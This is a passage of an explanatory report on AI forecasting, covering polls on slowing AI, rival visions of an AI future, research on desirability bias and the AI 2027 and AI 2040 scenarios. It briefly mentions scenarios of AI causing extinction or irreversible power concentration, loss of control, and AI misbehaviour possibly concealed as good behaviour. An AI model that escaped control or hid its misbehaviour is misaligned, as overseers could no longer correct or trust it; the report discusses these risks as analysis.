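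CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. Respondents generally wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down too or is already far enough behind.

Poll questions about superintelligence have mostly come from organisations that want to restrict it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published a poll in October 2025. According to a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 percent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and 5 percent supported the current fast, unregulated development. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute,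 a think tank, in which 63 percent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

News organisations with very different audiences got broadly similar answers, so it is fairly safe to say that most Americans want slower development. It is much less clear what they would give up for it. The Fox News question mentioned rivalry with China, but pollsters did not ask in any of the reported questions whether people would accept, say, a cancer treatment arriving five years later.

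### Rival views of a good future with AI

The case for fast development starts from what people would gain. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He thinks that within five to ten years of its arrival, people could defeat most diseases, lift billions out of poverty and renew liberal democracy. His argument is most detailed for biology. He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

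He is less confident about politics, and sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy or peace. He proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. Someone in a country outside the coalition could want the same cures and still object strongly to this plan.

By September 2026, Amodei still wanted the same future, but he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great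 and he believes that people can build it safely. His company would profit from the future he describes, and he admits that AI companies talking about benefits can sound like propagandists. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland and the AI Futures Project instead call for a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal.

Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as it can, go further than Amodei. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" in a 2023 manifesto. He also wrote there that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Delay does cause harm, and Amodei feels this personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But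 Andreessen drops the "if", much as in Nordmann's example about ageing, by treating the lives AI might save as certain. He also leaves out the lives it might end.

The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The signatories are not against AI in general. The preamble, which Zvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers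 and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers ask for controllable tools that solve specific problems in areas such as health and energy.

The signatories may therefore want many of the same cures as Amodei, but from narrower systems. The Statement is too short to explain who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how to enforce a ban in a country that rejected it. It also doesn't estimate how much people would lose by waiting if narrow tools turned out to be much less useful than a superintelligence.

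The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI calls for either kind of exceptional plan. They compare AI to electricity, and the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as opposing "both utopian and dystopian visions" that treat it as something like a separate species. In slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold over decades and advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". In this view, change is slow because companies must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new ability has much economic effect.

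Resilience means spreading defences across society, for example by making computer systems harder to attack. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nonproliferation, which means trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, burdens society more than resilience does. It also argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint.

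This preference rests largely on a forecast that ordinary institutions will have decades to adapt to AI. They can handle it in that time, but they will have far less if the AI Futures Project is right about the next few years. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, but says the policy advice may be right anyway. Stronger defences against cyberattack, for instance, would be useful on almost any timetable.

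Suppose researchers proved that a particular superintelligent system was safe and controllable. Amodei would presumably want a democracy to build it soon. Anyone who took the Statement literally would still insist on public support. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably want firms and public bodies to adopt it gradually under ordinary law. Much of the present disagreement would disappear, because it concerns how hard AI is to control and how quickly it will spread, but people would still disagree about who has to consent.

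### Who decides what is preferable

Designers have argued about the same question. The futures cone in Dunne and Raby's *Speculative Everything* (2013) has a preferable region, but it does not show for whom that region is preferable or who decided. Dunne and Raby raise this problem and say that governments and industry mostly make the choice now. They argue that designers "should not define futures for everyone else" (quoted by Trettien in *Dunne and Raby 2013*) but should work with ethicists, political scientists, economists and other experts to produce futures meant to start a public debate about what people want.

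Consulting specialists is better than leaving the choice to designers, but specialists may not want the same future as the public. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, experts were close to neutral about AI destroying many jobs, while the public was clearly against it. A panel of specialists could easily approve a future that most people living in it would reject. A public debate might reveal this disagreement, but it would not settle whose view prevails.

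Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes a similar complaint about superintelligence, saying that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that his institute did ask. A poll is a good way to find out that people object but a poor substitute for their consent, because respondents answer in seconds and those in one country cannot speak for the rest of the world. Agreement on the pace of AI also doesn't settle who should control it. When Fox News asked who should regulate AI, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president.

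Anyone who calls a future preferable can name the group that prefers it and give its reasons, as Gall and colleagues suggest, and report the views of the likely losers separately instead of averaging them in with the rest. This is more modest than identifying a single preferred region of futures, but it is the best answer available. If driverless trucks save each of a thousand households €50 a year and cost one driver a job paying €40,000 a year, the households gain €10,000 a year more than the driver loses. A government that both the households and the driver can vote out should decide whether the gain justifies the loss and whether the households should compensate the driver.

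## How hopes and fears distort forecasts, and how to check for it

How much people want a future can change how likely they think it is. Psychologists call this desirability bias. It is harder to demonstrate than to accuse someone of, partly because several other things look like it.

### Belief, persuasion and hope

In April 2019 Elon Musk said he was very confident that Tesla would have driverless taxis on the road the following year. Within weeks, the company raised more than $2 billion from investors. Tesla did not start charging for rides in such cars until June 2025, and then only in part of Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car.

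Musk may have wanted the taxis so much that he overestimated their chances. He may instead have privately doubted the forecast but made it to persuade investors, customers or his own engineers. Or he may have been stating an aim as a forecast, like a coach who says the team will win on Saturday. His words alone don't show which explanation is right.

A speaker's later actions and answers can help show whether they believe their forecast. A company that has already rented depots and hired cleaners for the launch date probably believes in it. Someone who was only expressing a hope may readily put the probability at about 30 percent when asked. The difference matters because a listener can discount a sales pitch, while a sincere but biased expert may not know that anything is wrong with the estimate.

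People can act on their wishes, so a hopeful forecast may also be correct. The review *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) therefore covers only outcomes that participants could not influence.

Excessive optimism does not always come from desire, either. People tend to say that they are less likely than average to suffer various misfortunes, but this may not be wishful thinking. In the data analysed in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, participants' answers seem to have depended on how rare an event was rather than how much they wanted it. The largest apparent biases concerned marrying a millionaire and marrying a film star, which participants thought were the rarest events and rated as close to neutral in desirability.

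### Experiments on wishful thinking

Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. This does not show that hope caused the expectations, because people may have heard mostly good news about their own candidate or supported the one they thought would win. To show that desire changes a forecast, an experimenter has to decide at random what each person will want.

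Krizan and Windschitl describe a 1951 experiment in which a psychologist named Marks had children play a card game. The packs contained known proportions of picture cards, from 10 to 90 percent. There were two packs for each proportion, one in which drawing a picture card won the child a point and one in which it lost a point. Before each draw, Marks asked whether the child really expected a picture card. With 10 percent picture cards, almost half of the children expected one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point.

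The effect was much smaller in adults. In 1953 another psychologist, Irwin, repeated the game with university students. They expected the marked card in 61 percent of cases when it would win them points and in 48 percent when it would lose them points. Rotter objected the next year that participants had no need to separate their expectations from their wishes, so they might have said what they hoped for.

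Krizan and Windschitl found 17 reports of experiments in which researchers varied how much people wanted an outcome, and combined the results where they could.

| Type of event | What participants gave | Groups | People | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A yes-or-no prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it were 2.26 times as high |
| Games of chance | A probability or a confidence rating | 9 | 286 | Rating rose by 0.01 standard deviations |
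| More realistic events, such as contests between people | A probability | 5 | 409 | Rating rose by 0.20 standard deviations |

Multiplying the odds by 2.26 is a substantial effect. If half of a group would predict a card when it was unwanted, about 69 percent would predict it when it was wanted. Asking or paying people to be accurate made little difference. The odds were multiplied by 2.09 when people were encouraged in this way and by 2.31 when they weren't, though there were too few studies to rule out a larger difference.

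In games of chance, however, the effect disappeared when people gave a probability. One likely reason is that a participant who knows that half the cards are marked can answer "50 percent". If asked for a yes or no, the same participant has two equally good guesses and may as well choose the more pleasant one. Consistent with this, desire appeared to have the most influence when the true chance was 50 percent, although the differences between proportions were not statistically clear. These results are a good reason to ask forecasters for a probability rather than a yes or no.

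*The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) reports seven experiments that found almost no evidence that people judge an outcome more likely because they want it. In four of them, people looked at a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and estimated the chance of drawing one colour. They gave no higher estimates when that colour would win them money. In two others, people read about rivals, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Making one rival more appealing did not make readers think that rival more likely to win, though promising readers a prize if that rival won had a slight effect. In the last, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week, and those who would profit from a large move did not think one more likely.

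Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire can affect which evidence comes to mind but not how people judge a given body of evidence. This would explain the lack of bias in experiments with beads in a jar, where all the evidence is in view. A forecaster predicting the state of a technology in 2040 has to decide what counts as evidence, so desire can have much more influence.

Some of the experiments on realistic events support this. In one by Klein, people stood to win $15 if a certain contestant won an estimation contest. They were over-optimistic about that contestant only after learning who had won the first round, apparently because they interpreted this ambiguous evidence in favour of the result they wanted. In two experiments, Price assigned participants to arbitrary teams, and they gave their own team's dart player a chance of winning 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing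 team did. But Krizan and Windschitl found no overall bias in a trivia contest. People were too optimistic about a teammate on easy topics, such as fast food, and too pessimistic on hard ones, such as baroque music, probably because they forgot that the opponent would find the topic just as easy or hard. The average of 0.20 standard deviations therefore combines very different results. If estimates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that average would equal 3 points.

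### Do people believe their optimistic forecasts?

Simmons and Massey (2012) took up Rotter's question in *Is Optimism Real?* In 2010 they asked 770 American football fans to predict the winner of one game. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest a game between two teams they had no strong feelings about. Each fan was offered either a $5 or a $50 gift certificate for a correct prediction. If fans were backing their team only out of loyalty, the larger prize should have made many of them stop.

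The larger reward had little effect. Among fans predicting their own team's game, 81 percent picked their team when offered $5 for a correct prediction and 76 percent when offered $50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking one's own team is sensible if it is the stronger one, so Simmons and Massey used Las Vegas betting odds to identify the stronger team in each game. The odds that fans of the weaker team would pick the stronger one were only about a fifth of the odds for neutral fans.

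Simmons and Massey then looked only at "true believers", who made up 41 percent of the sample. These participants gave their chosen team more than a 50 percent chance of winning, said a loss would surprise them more than a win, rated themselves extremely motivated to be accurate and said they genuinely believed their prediction. They were still clearly optimistic about their own teams, though less so than the whole sample.

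This is strong evidence that many optimistic forecasts are sincere, but weaker evidence that desire causes them, because nobody assigned the fans to their teams. A longtime fan may instead be too optimistic because they know more about their team's strengths than about its opponent's.

In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) offers a different explanation. Having a stake in an outcome arouses people, and they mistake the arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. In his experiments, having a stake raised people's estimates of the likelihood of both wanted and unwanted events, compared with neutral ones. If he is right, studies that compare only wanted outcomes with unwanted ones can miss the effect, because the two increases cancel out. People who long for superintelligence and people who dread it could then both overestimate its chances.

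The experiments leave little doubt that desire can sway a yes-or-no guess. Its effect on probability estimates is small on average, and may be zero when people can see the odds. None of these studies tested forecasts of a technology decades away. But Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know that others will soon check their answers. Nobody can soon check a forecast for 2050, so long-range forecasts may be more biased than estimates of beads in a jar.

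### Expert panels and how to correct them

The most direct evidence about experts comes from Delphi studies, in which a panel gives anonymous estimates, sees a summary of the group's answers and can then revise them. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six such studies whose panellists had rated how likely and how desirable each future development was. The panellists consistently gave desirable developments a higher probability than neutral ones, and undesirable developments a lower one. The gap shrank as they revised their estimates but did not always disappear.

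Ecken and colleagues propose a way to measure and remove the effect once the panel has finished. Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021) tried it on a study of European football and describe it in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* as an adjustment of each expert's probability according to that expert's desirability rating. They found it laborious and recommend simpler statistics, such as removing the part of the probability ratings that desirability can predict. In the simplest version,

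adjusted p = p − b(d − 3),

where p is the expert's probability, d is the desirability rating on a scale from 1 to 5 with 3 as neutral, and b is how much the probability rises, on average, for each extra point of desirability.

Suppose a panel is estimating the chance that driverless taxis will reach the planner's city by 2030, and that b is 6 percentage points. An enthusiast who rates the taxis 5 and gives them a 70 percent chance gets an adjusted estimate of 58 percent. An opponent who rates them 1 and gives them a 40 percent chance gets 52 percent, so the adjustment reduces their disagreement from 30 points to 6.

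This correction assumes that desire caused the whole pattern, which is often wrong. The enthusiast may work for a taxi company and know that it has nearly finished its tests. The adjustment then removes knowledge along with bias, so it is safer to publish both the original and adjusted numbers, and to ask the experts for their evidence if the two differ widely. The method also fails if everyone on the panel wants the taxis equally, because there is then no variation from which to estimate b. Averaging the answers does not cancel an error that all the panellists share. Ecken and colleagues are right to worry most about such panels.

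### Did AI forecasters predict success within their lifetimes?

People have long suspected that AI researchers predict success late in their own lifetimes, while they could still benefit from it. The writer Kevin Kelly called a general form of this idea the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall near the end of the predictor's expected lifetime. Human-level AI looks like a good test of the law, since some people hope it will cure ageing.

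Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive for *How We're Predicting AI*. If the Maes-Garreau law held, a forecaster of 30 would typically expect AI in about fifty years and one of 70 in about ten, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the correlation in this dataset was −0.017, practically zero. There is therefore no sign of this effect, though hope may have affected the predictions in other ways.

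Critics also cited the dataset to claim that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traces that finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agree with her.

The best-known remaining pattern is that forecasters tended to put AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this "moving horizon" bias but notes that the dataset is small. A forecast of twenty years is convenient because it is near enough to attract money and far enough away that few people will remember it. But an honest forecaster could also produce this pattern. If they always thought AI had about a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in each year that it had not yet arrived, their median would always be about twenty years away. We would then need to explain why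 they never learned anything that changed their estimate of 3.4 percent.

### Fear

If Vosgerau is right, dread can raise a probability estimate just as hope can. Fear may also affect what people pay attention to. Someone who often worries about an AI catastrophe may have imagined many ways it could happen and few ways to prevent it. Each imagined route then comes to mind easily and seems more likely than it is.

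A wish not to be alarmed can have the opposite effect. In laboratory experiments on anxiety, economists found that people recognised a pattern less accurately and less confidently when it meant they might get an electric shock. The bias grew when the pattern was harder to make out, and paying people more for accuracy did not clearly reduce it. Evidence about the dangers of advanced AI is much more ambiguous than a pattern on a screen. An official who would have to act on a warning, or a parent who would rather not think about it, has a reason to read that evidence as less alarming than it is.

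These effects are hard to tell apart in surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines were more likely than others to put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent. This might be a reason for concern, since thinking about a subject ought to improve one's forecasts, but the paper acknowledges that people may have thought about it a lot because they were already worried.

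### Motives in the debate about AI

Everyone who forecasts AI for a living stands to gain from being right, and most also have views about what should happen. The motives below are possibilities, not findings about particular people.

| Forecaster | Possible motive | Likely effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Executive of an AI company | To attract investors and staff | Powerful AI seems closer |
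| | To avoid regulation and lawsuits | Catastrophe seems less likely |
| Campaigner for AI safety | To attract attention and donations | AI seems closer and more dangerous |
| | To live in a world that is not in danger | AI seems further off and safer |
| Sceptic with a public record of doubt | To avoid admitting a mistake | AI seems further off |
| Worker whose job AI might take | To keep the job | AI seems less capable |
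| | To be ready for the worst | AI seems more capable |

People often have conflicting motives, so knowing someone's job does not tell us which way their forecast is biased. A campaigner who warns about AI would be embarrassed if it turned out to be harmless, but presumably also relieved.

Who answers a survey can also bias its results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to become AI researchers. If so, forecasts from a survey of researchers could be too optimistic even if no one's wishes influenced their judgement.

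Social pressure can also make people say less than they believe. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked specialists how likely it was that digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences of their own, would exist by 2040, and what they thought their colleagues would say. Experts in AI research and policy guessed on average that the median answer in their group would be 32 percent, but it was 50 percent. One explanation in the paper is that people hesitate to mention early dates in professional company, which makes such views look rarer than they are. Another is that people who expect digital minds soon were more willing to take the survey. If the first explanation is right, these experts sound more sceptical in public than they are.

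In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with a background in machine learning said when they thought humanity should build AGI. Those who wanted more powerful systems "as fast as possible" had very different technical beliefs from those who wanted never to build it. This difference does not prove that their preferences shaped their beliefs, because the beliefs may have come first. That would be reasonable, since anyone who thinks AGI is impossible to control has a good reason not to want it.

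A motive therefore does not refute a forecast. What it does affect is how much a listener should learn from the bare fact that someone made it. Suppose a listener gives AGI by 2030 a 30 percent chance and then hears an executive predict it. Suppose too that executives in this position would predict it 90 percent of the time if it were really coming, and 80 percent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the listener's new estimate should be

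(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33.

The prediction is almost no evidence either way, so it is a mistake to lower the estimate below 30 percent because of it, as people do when they treat hype as evidence *against* a technology. If a well-known sceptic made the same prediction, and would do so 50 percent of the time if AGI were coming but only 5 percent of the time if it were not, the estimate should rise to about 81 percent.

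These percentages are invented, and real motives are harder to judge. A company that warns that its product is dangerous seems to be speaking against its own interest, but the warning also advertises how powerful the product is. Listeners can avoid much of the problem by checking the argument instead of the speaker. For example, if an executive publishes test results that outsiders can reproduce, the executive's motive hardly matters.

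### When an expected future comes to seem acceptable

Expectations can also affect what people want. Krizan and Windschitl mention the bandwagon effect, in which voters come to prefer the candidate they expect to win. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested a broader version in a 2002 paper on "sour grapes" and "sweet lemons". Before the 2000 presidential election, they gave people different information about how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Democrats and Republicans rated a victory for either man, even the other party's candidate, as more desirable when it seemed more likely, but people without a party did not. In a second study, students showed a similar pattern when judging a change in tuition fees that mattered to them.

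Making peace with something one cannot change is often sensible and may make life more bearable. It causes trouble when people take the resulting approval as evidence that the future is good, or when the future could still be changed.

Both problems arise when people call advanced AI inevitable. That means it will arrive whatever anyone does, and few published forecasts support so strong a claim. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 20 percent chance that their panel would *not* agree this century that AGI exists. The AI Futures Project forecasts much earlier dates, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so its forecasts cannot show that slowing it is impossible.

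In the 1960s, governments and airlines widely expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel. Congress stopped paying for the American one in 1971, and Concorde, its Anglo-French rival, made its last commercial flight in 2003. AI differs in that more companies are competing to build it and the possible profits are far larger. Those are good reasons to think that AI would be hard to stop, but forecasters still have to argue for that conclusion and give it a probability.

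Amodei calls a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. These are separate claims, and someone could consistently want a pause while doubting that governments would agree to one. If people hear often enough that no pause is possible, some may stop wanting one, and pollsters may record their resignation as support for continued development. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming can make the same mistake by deciding it would not be worth having because they don't expect to see it.

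### Checks

A panel can begin by asking each member to rate the probability and desirability of each development, then checking whether the members who like a development most also think it most likely. The panel should check each development separately, because desirable developments may be more likely than undesirable ones in some fields. A positive correlation shows where to look for bias but does not prove it. For example, the correlation of 0.39 between expectation and approval in Brauner and colleagues' survey of AI experts had several possible causes. A correlation of zero does not rule out bias either, because members who all want the same thing may all be biased in the same direction.

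The panel in *Drugs foresight 2020* thought it very desirable but unlikely that new laws would greatly reduce the supply of designer drugs. It expected new synthetic drugs to become much more common, which it did not want. These overall ratings show that the panel's members could tell their hopes from their expectations, but not that their forecasts were right.

Collecting arguments on both sides before anyone gives a number also helps. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* lists desirability bias among the problems that affect panellists' initial estimates. Beiderbeck and colleagues gave each of their 110 experts two arguments for and two against every statement, with separate boxes for adding more of each. If Bar-Hillel and Budescu are right that desire affects which evidence comes to mind, this should help more than telling people to be objective.

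Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds, and by how much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent. If mathematicians confirm the solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026, those who said 30 percent should revise their other forecasts of what AI can do. If they reply that such problems were never a good test, it is fair to ask why they did not say so in 2025. AI optimists and pessimists should both be asked what would change their minds. An optimist could name the kind of accident that would make them doubt that companies can control AI, and a pessimist could say how many years without a serious accident would reassure them.

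Participants in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* read short arguments about AI risk, and their views hardly changed. That may be because the arguments were weak or already familiar, but people who cannot name any evidence that would change their minds are probably not reporting an estimate.

Another test is to imagine that the same evidence pointed to an unwelcome outcome instead of a welcome one, or the reverse. An optimist who extends a trend in AI's knowledge of biology to predict new cures should also extend it to predict help for people making biological weapons, unless there is a relevant difference. A pessimist who treats each case of AI misbehaviour as a warning should not dismiss a year of good behaviour as concealment without further evidence. A sceptic who cited low scores on a test as proof of AI's limits cannot call the test meaningless once the scores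 are high. The planner's city could ask its transport staff how much evidence they would want before forecasting that driverless buses will replace the city's bus drivers, and then require the same amount before forecasting the driverless taxis they hope for.

Comparing a forecast with those of people less invested in the subject is useful, but they may also know less about it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, described in a post it wrote with Rose Hadshar. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The superforecasters had less reason to think of AI as important, but Todd's review found that superforecasters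 later underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did. Outsiders aren't necessarily right when they disagree with experts, so a gap between the two groups is a reason to find out which has missed something.

Bets are good at exposing claims that the speaker does not believe, because they make exaggeration expensive. They are less effective against sincere bias, as Simmons and Massey showed with $50 prizes. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert and Bloomfield, 2009) reports that people bet more heavily on events they want. In its laboratory markets, these bets distorted other traders' beliefs, so a betting price can spread the bias it was supposed to correct.

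Scoring forecasts with a rule such as Brier's is a better check because it accumulates evidence over many forecasts, although experience alone may not cure the bias. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) found that football fans remained optimistic about their teams throughout a season of disappointing results. A forecaster's record should therefore be split into wanted and unwanted outcomes. Suppose someone gives 60 percent to equal numbers of wanted and unwanted events, and 45 percent of the wanted ones and 75 percent of the unwanted ones happen. The forecasts match the overall average of 60 percent, but they show a clear desirability bias because they were too high for wanted events and too low for unwanted ones.

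Neither method works directly for the most extreme AI forecasts, because nobody could collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone. Forecasters who expect this can still commit to predictions about earlier events, such as a specific failure of control within two years. Those who expect AI to cure most diseases can likewise commit to predictions about the results of particular clinical trials.

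## AI 2027 and AI 2040, a forecast and a recommendation from the same authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean helped write both *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast about superintelligence that they dislike, and *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a recommendation that they think governments will probably ignore. Many readers of *AI 2040* have had trouble distinguishing what its authors expect from what they want.

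### A forecast its authors dislike

The authors wrote the forecast by describing events up to the middle of 2025, then repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo calls the result a "scenario forecast" in an interview with Lawfare.

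AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that develops AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, AI has made OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50 percent faster. In mid-2026, China, about six months behind, starts to merge its AI research around a single company. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In their introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say the scenario ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

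The authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then added the slowdown ending to show something more hopeful from roughly the same starting point, which took them several attempts. The race ending is therefore closer to a forecast, while the slowdown mainly shows that a better outcome is possible. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi compares the slowdown to a Hail Mary, the desperate long pass that a losing American football team throws in the last seconds.

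The authors wrote on the front page of AI 2027 that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers, reports that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began and 2028 when it finished. The other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. Anyone who read the title as the authors' expected date for AGI was therefore off by one to eight years, depending on the author.

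### How the forecast has fared

Hamamoto reports that in August 2026 the authors estimated events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in AI 2027. The scenario takes about 33 months to get from its publication to the end of 2027. At the estimated pace, events would reach the same point after 37 to 47 months, between about May 2028 and March 2029. The authors made this estimate before METR's assessment of Anthropic led them to bring their forecasts forward, so they would probably estimate a faster pace now.

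Some of the details have also held up. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander credits the scenario with predicting that coding agents would take over quickly in early 2026. Kokotajlo says that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. Both men co-wrote *AI 2027*, so neither is neutral, but Zvi, who was not an author, also calls its predictions remarkably accurate so far.

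These good marks are for the easier part of the forecast. The authors said at the time that their account of 2025 and 2026 was much better grounded than the rest, because they could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, the story depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the endings depend on what goals the resulting systems have and what governments do about them. Accurate predictions of test scores don't show that the forecast is right about any of these later developments. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the authors paid to criticise their second scenario, thinks AI's effects outside the industry have been underwhelming so far, given how capable the systems are.

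### A recommendation its authors do not expect

Critics complained that *AI 2027* offered no practical way out. The launch post for *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's second scenario, calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the authors consider it "plausible enough to aim for".

In the story, AI is the main issue in the American election of 2028, and in 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown to China, which accepts. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had done nothing. The two countries inspect each other's data centres, and most of the world joins the agreement. Companies keep developing AI, but more slowly, and they make their research public. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, governments pause its development. By then AI and robots do most of the work, and fees on computing power and robots fund an income for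 every American adult. In 2040 governments decide they can trust AI with much of their authority, and the development of superintelligence resumes.

According to Hamamoto, the authors presented their policy as a story to test whether they could write a detailed and plausible account of its success. They think most proposals about AI fail this test.

They deliberately applied it unevenly. Astral Codex Ten explains that the United States in the story makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally, even if that means trying to thwart the Americans. The American president is wise by "narrative fiat" and needs no further motive, but China needs believable reasons to agree. It shares American worries about disruption and loss of control, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

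This is a sensible rule for advice. A doctor can tell a smoker what would happen if he stopped, without predicting that he will, but she can't also assume that his friends will stop offering him cigarettes. Similarly, AI 2040 recommends that the United States adopt Plan A, assumes for the story that it does, and predicts what would follow. That prediction is a conditional forecast, so it could be accurate even if the United States never adopts the plan. But it would be a mistake to quote the story's cures and incomes as things to expect in the 2030s.

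However, the assumption requires Americans to keep making good decisions for a decade, through mass unemployment and several elections. The authors attribute these decisions to trustworthy AI advisers that help voters and politicians see where each policy leads. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, calls this stretch of it a "pleasant fantasy".

### The plans it competes with

The scenario also sketches what might happen if the United States chose differently. The table gives the authors' estimates as Hamamoto reports them. The third column shows the range of odds across five of the six authors, and the last column shows Lifland's own odds.

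| Plan | What happens | Chance that it happens | Chance of a great future if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together and check on each other | 3–15% | 42% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra time on safety | 8–15% | 25% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 8–25% | 25% |
| C | The leading company gives up some of its lead for safety | 10–20% | 20% |
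| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 10% |
| S | Governments halt the most advanced development indefinitely | Not estimated separately | Not estimated |

All five authors consider Plan D the most likely, and Lifland rates it the worst. Plan A is rated the best and given some of the lowest odds.

The figures help to explain why someone might recommend a plan that probably won't happen. Suppose a campaign moved five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. On Lifland's estimates, the chance of a great future would rise by

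0.05 × (0.42 − 0.10) = 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. That is a large gain if the future of humanity is at stake. Kokotajlo makes the same point without numbers, in a remark that Zvi quotes: it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The third column shows little sign of wishful thinking, since the authors think their favourite plan is unlikely and the one they dread is likely. Hope could more easily have affected the last column, because the person estimating how well Plan A would turn out had spent a year working on it. Fear could similarly have affected the figures for Plan D.

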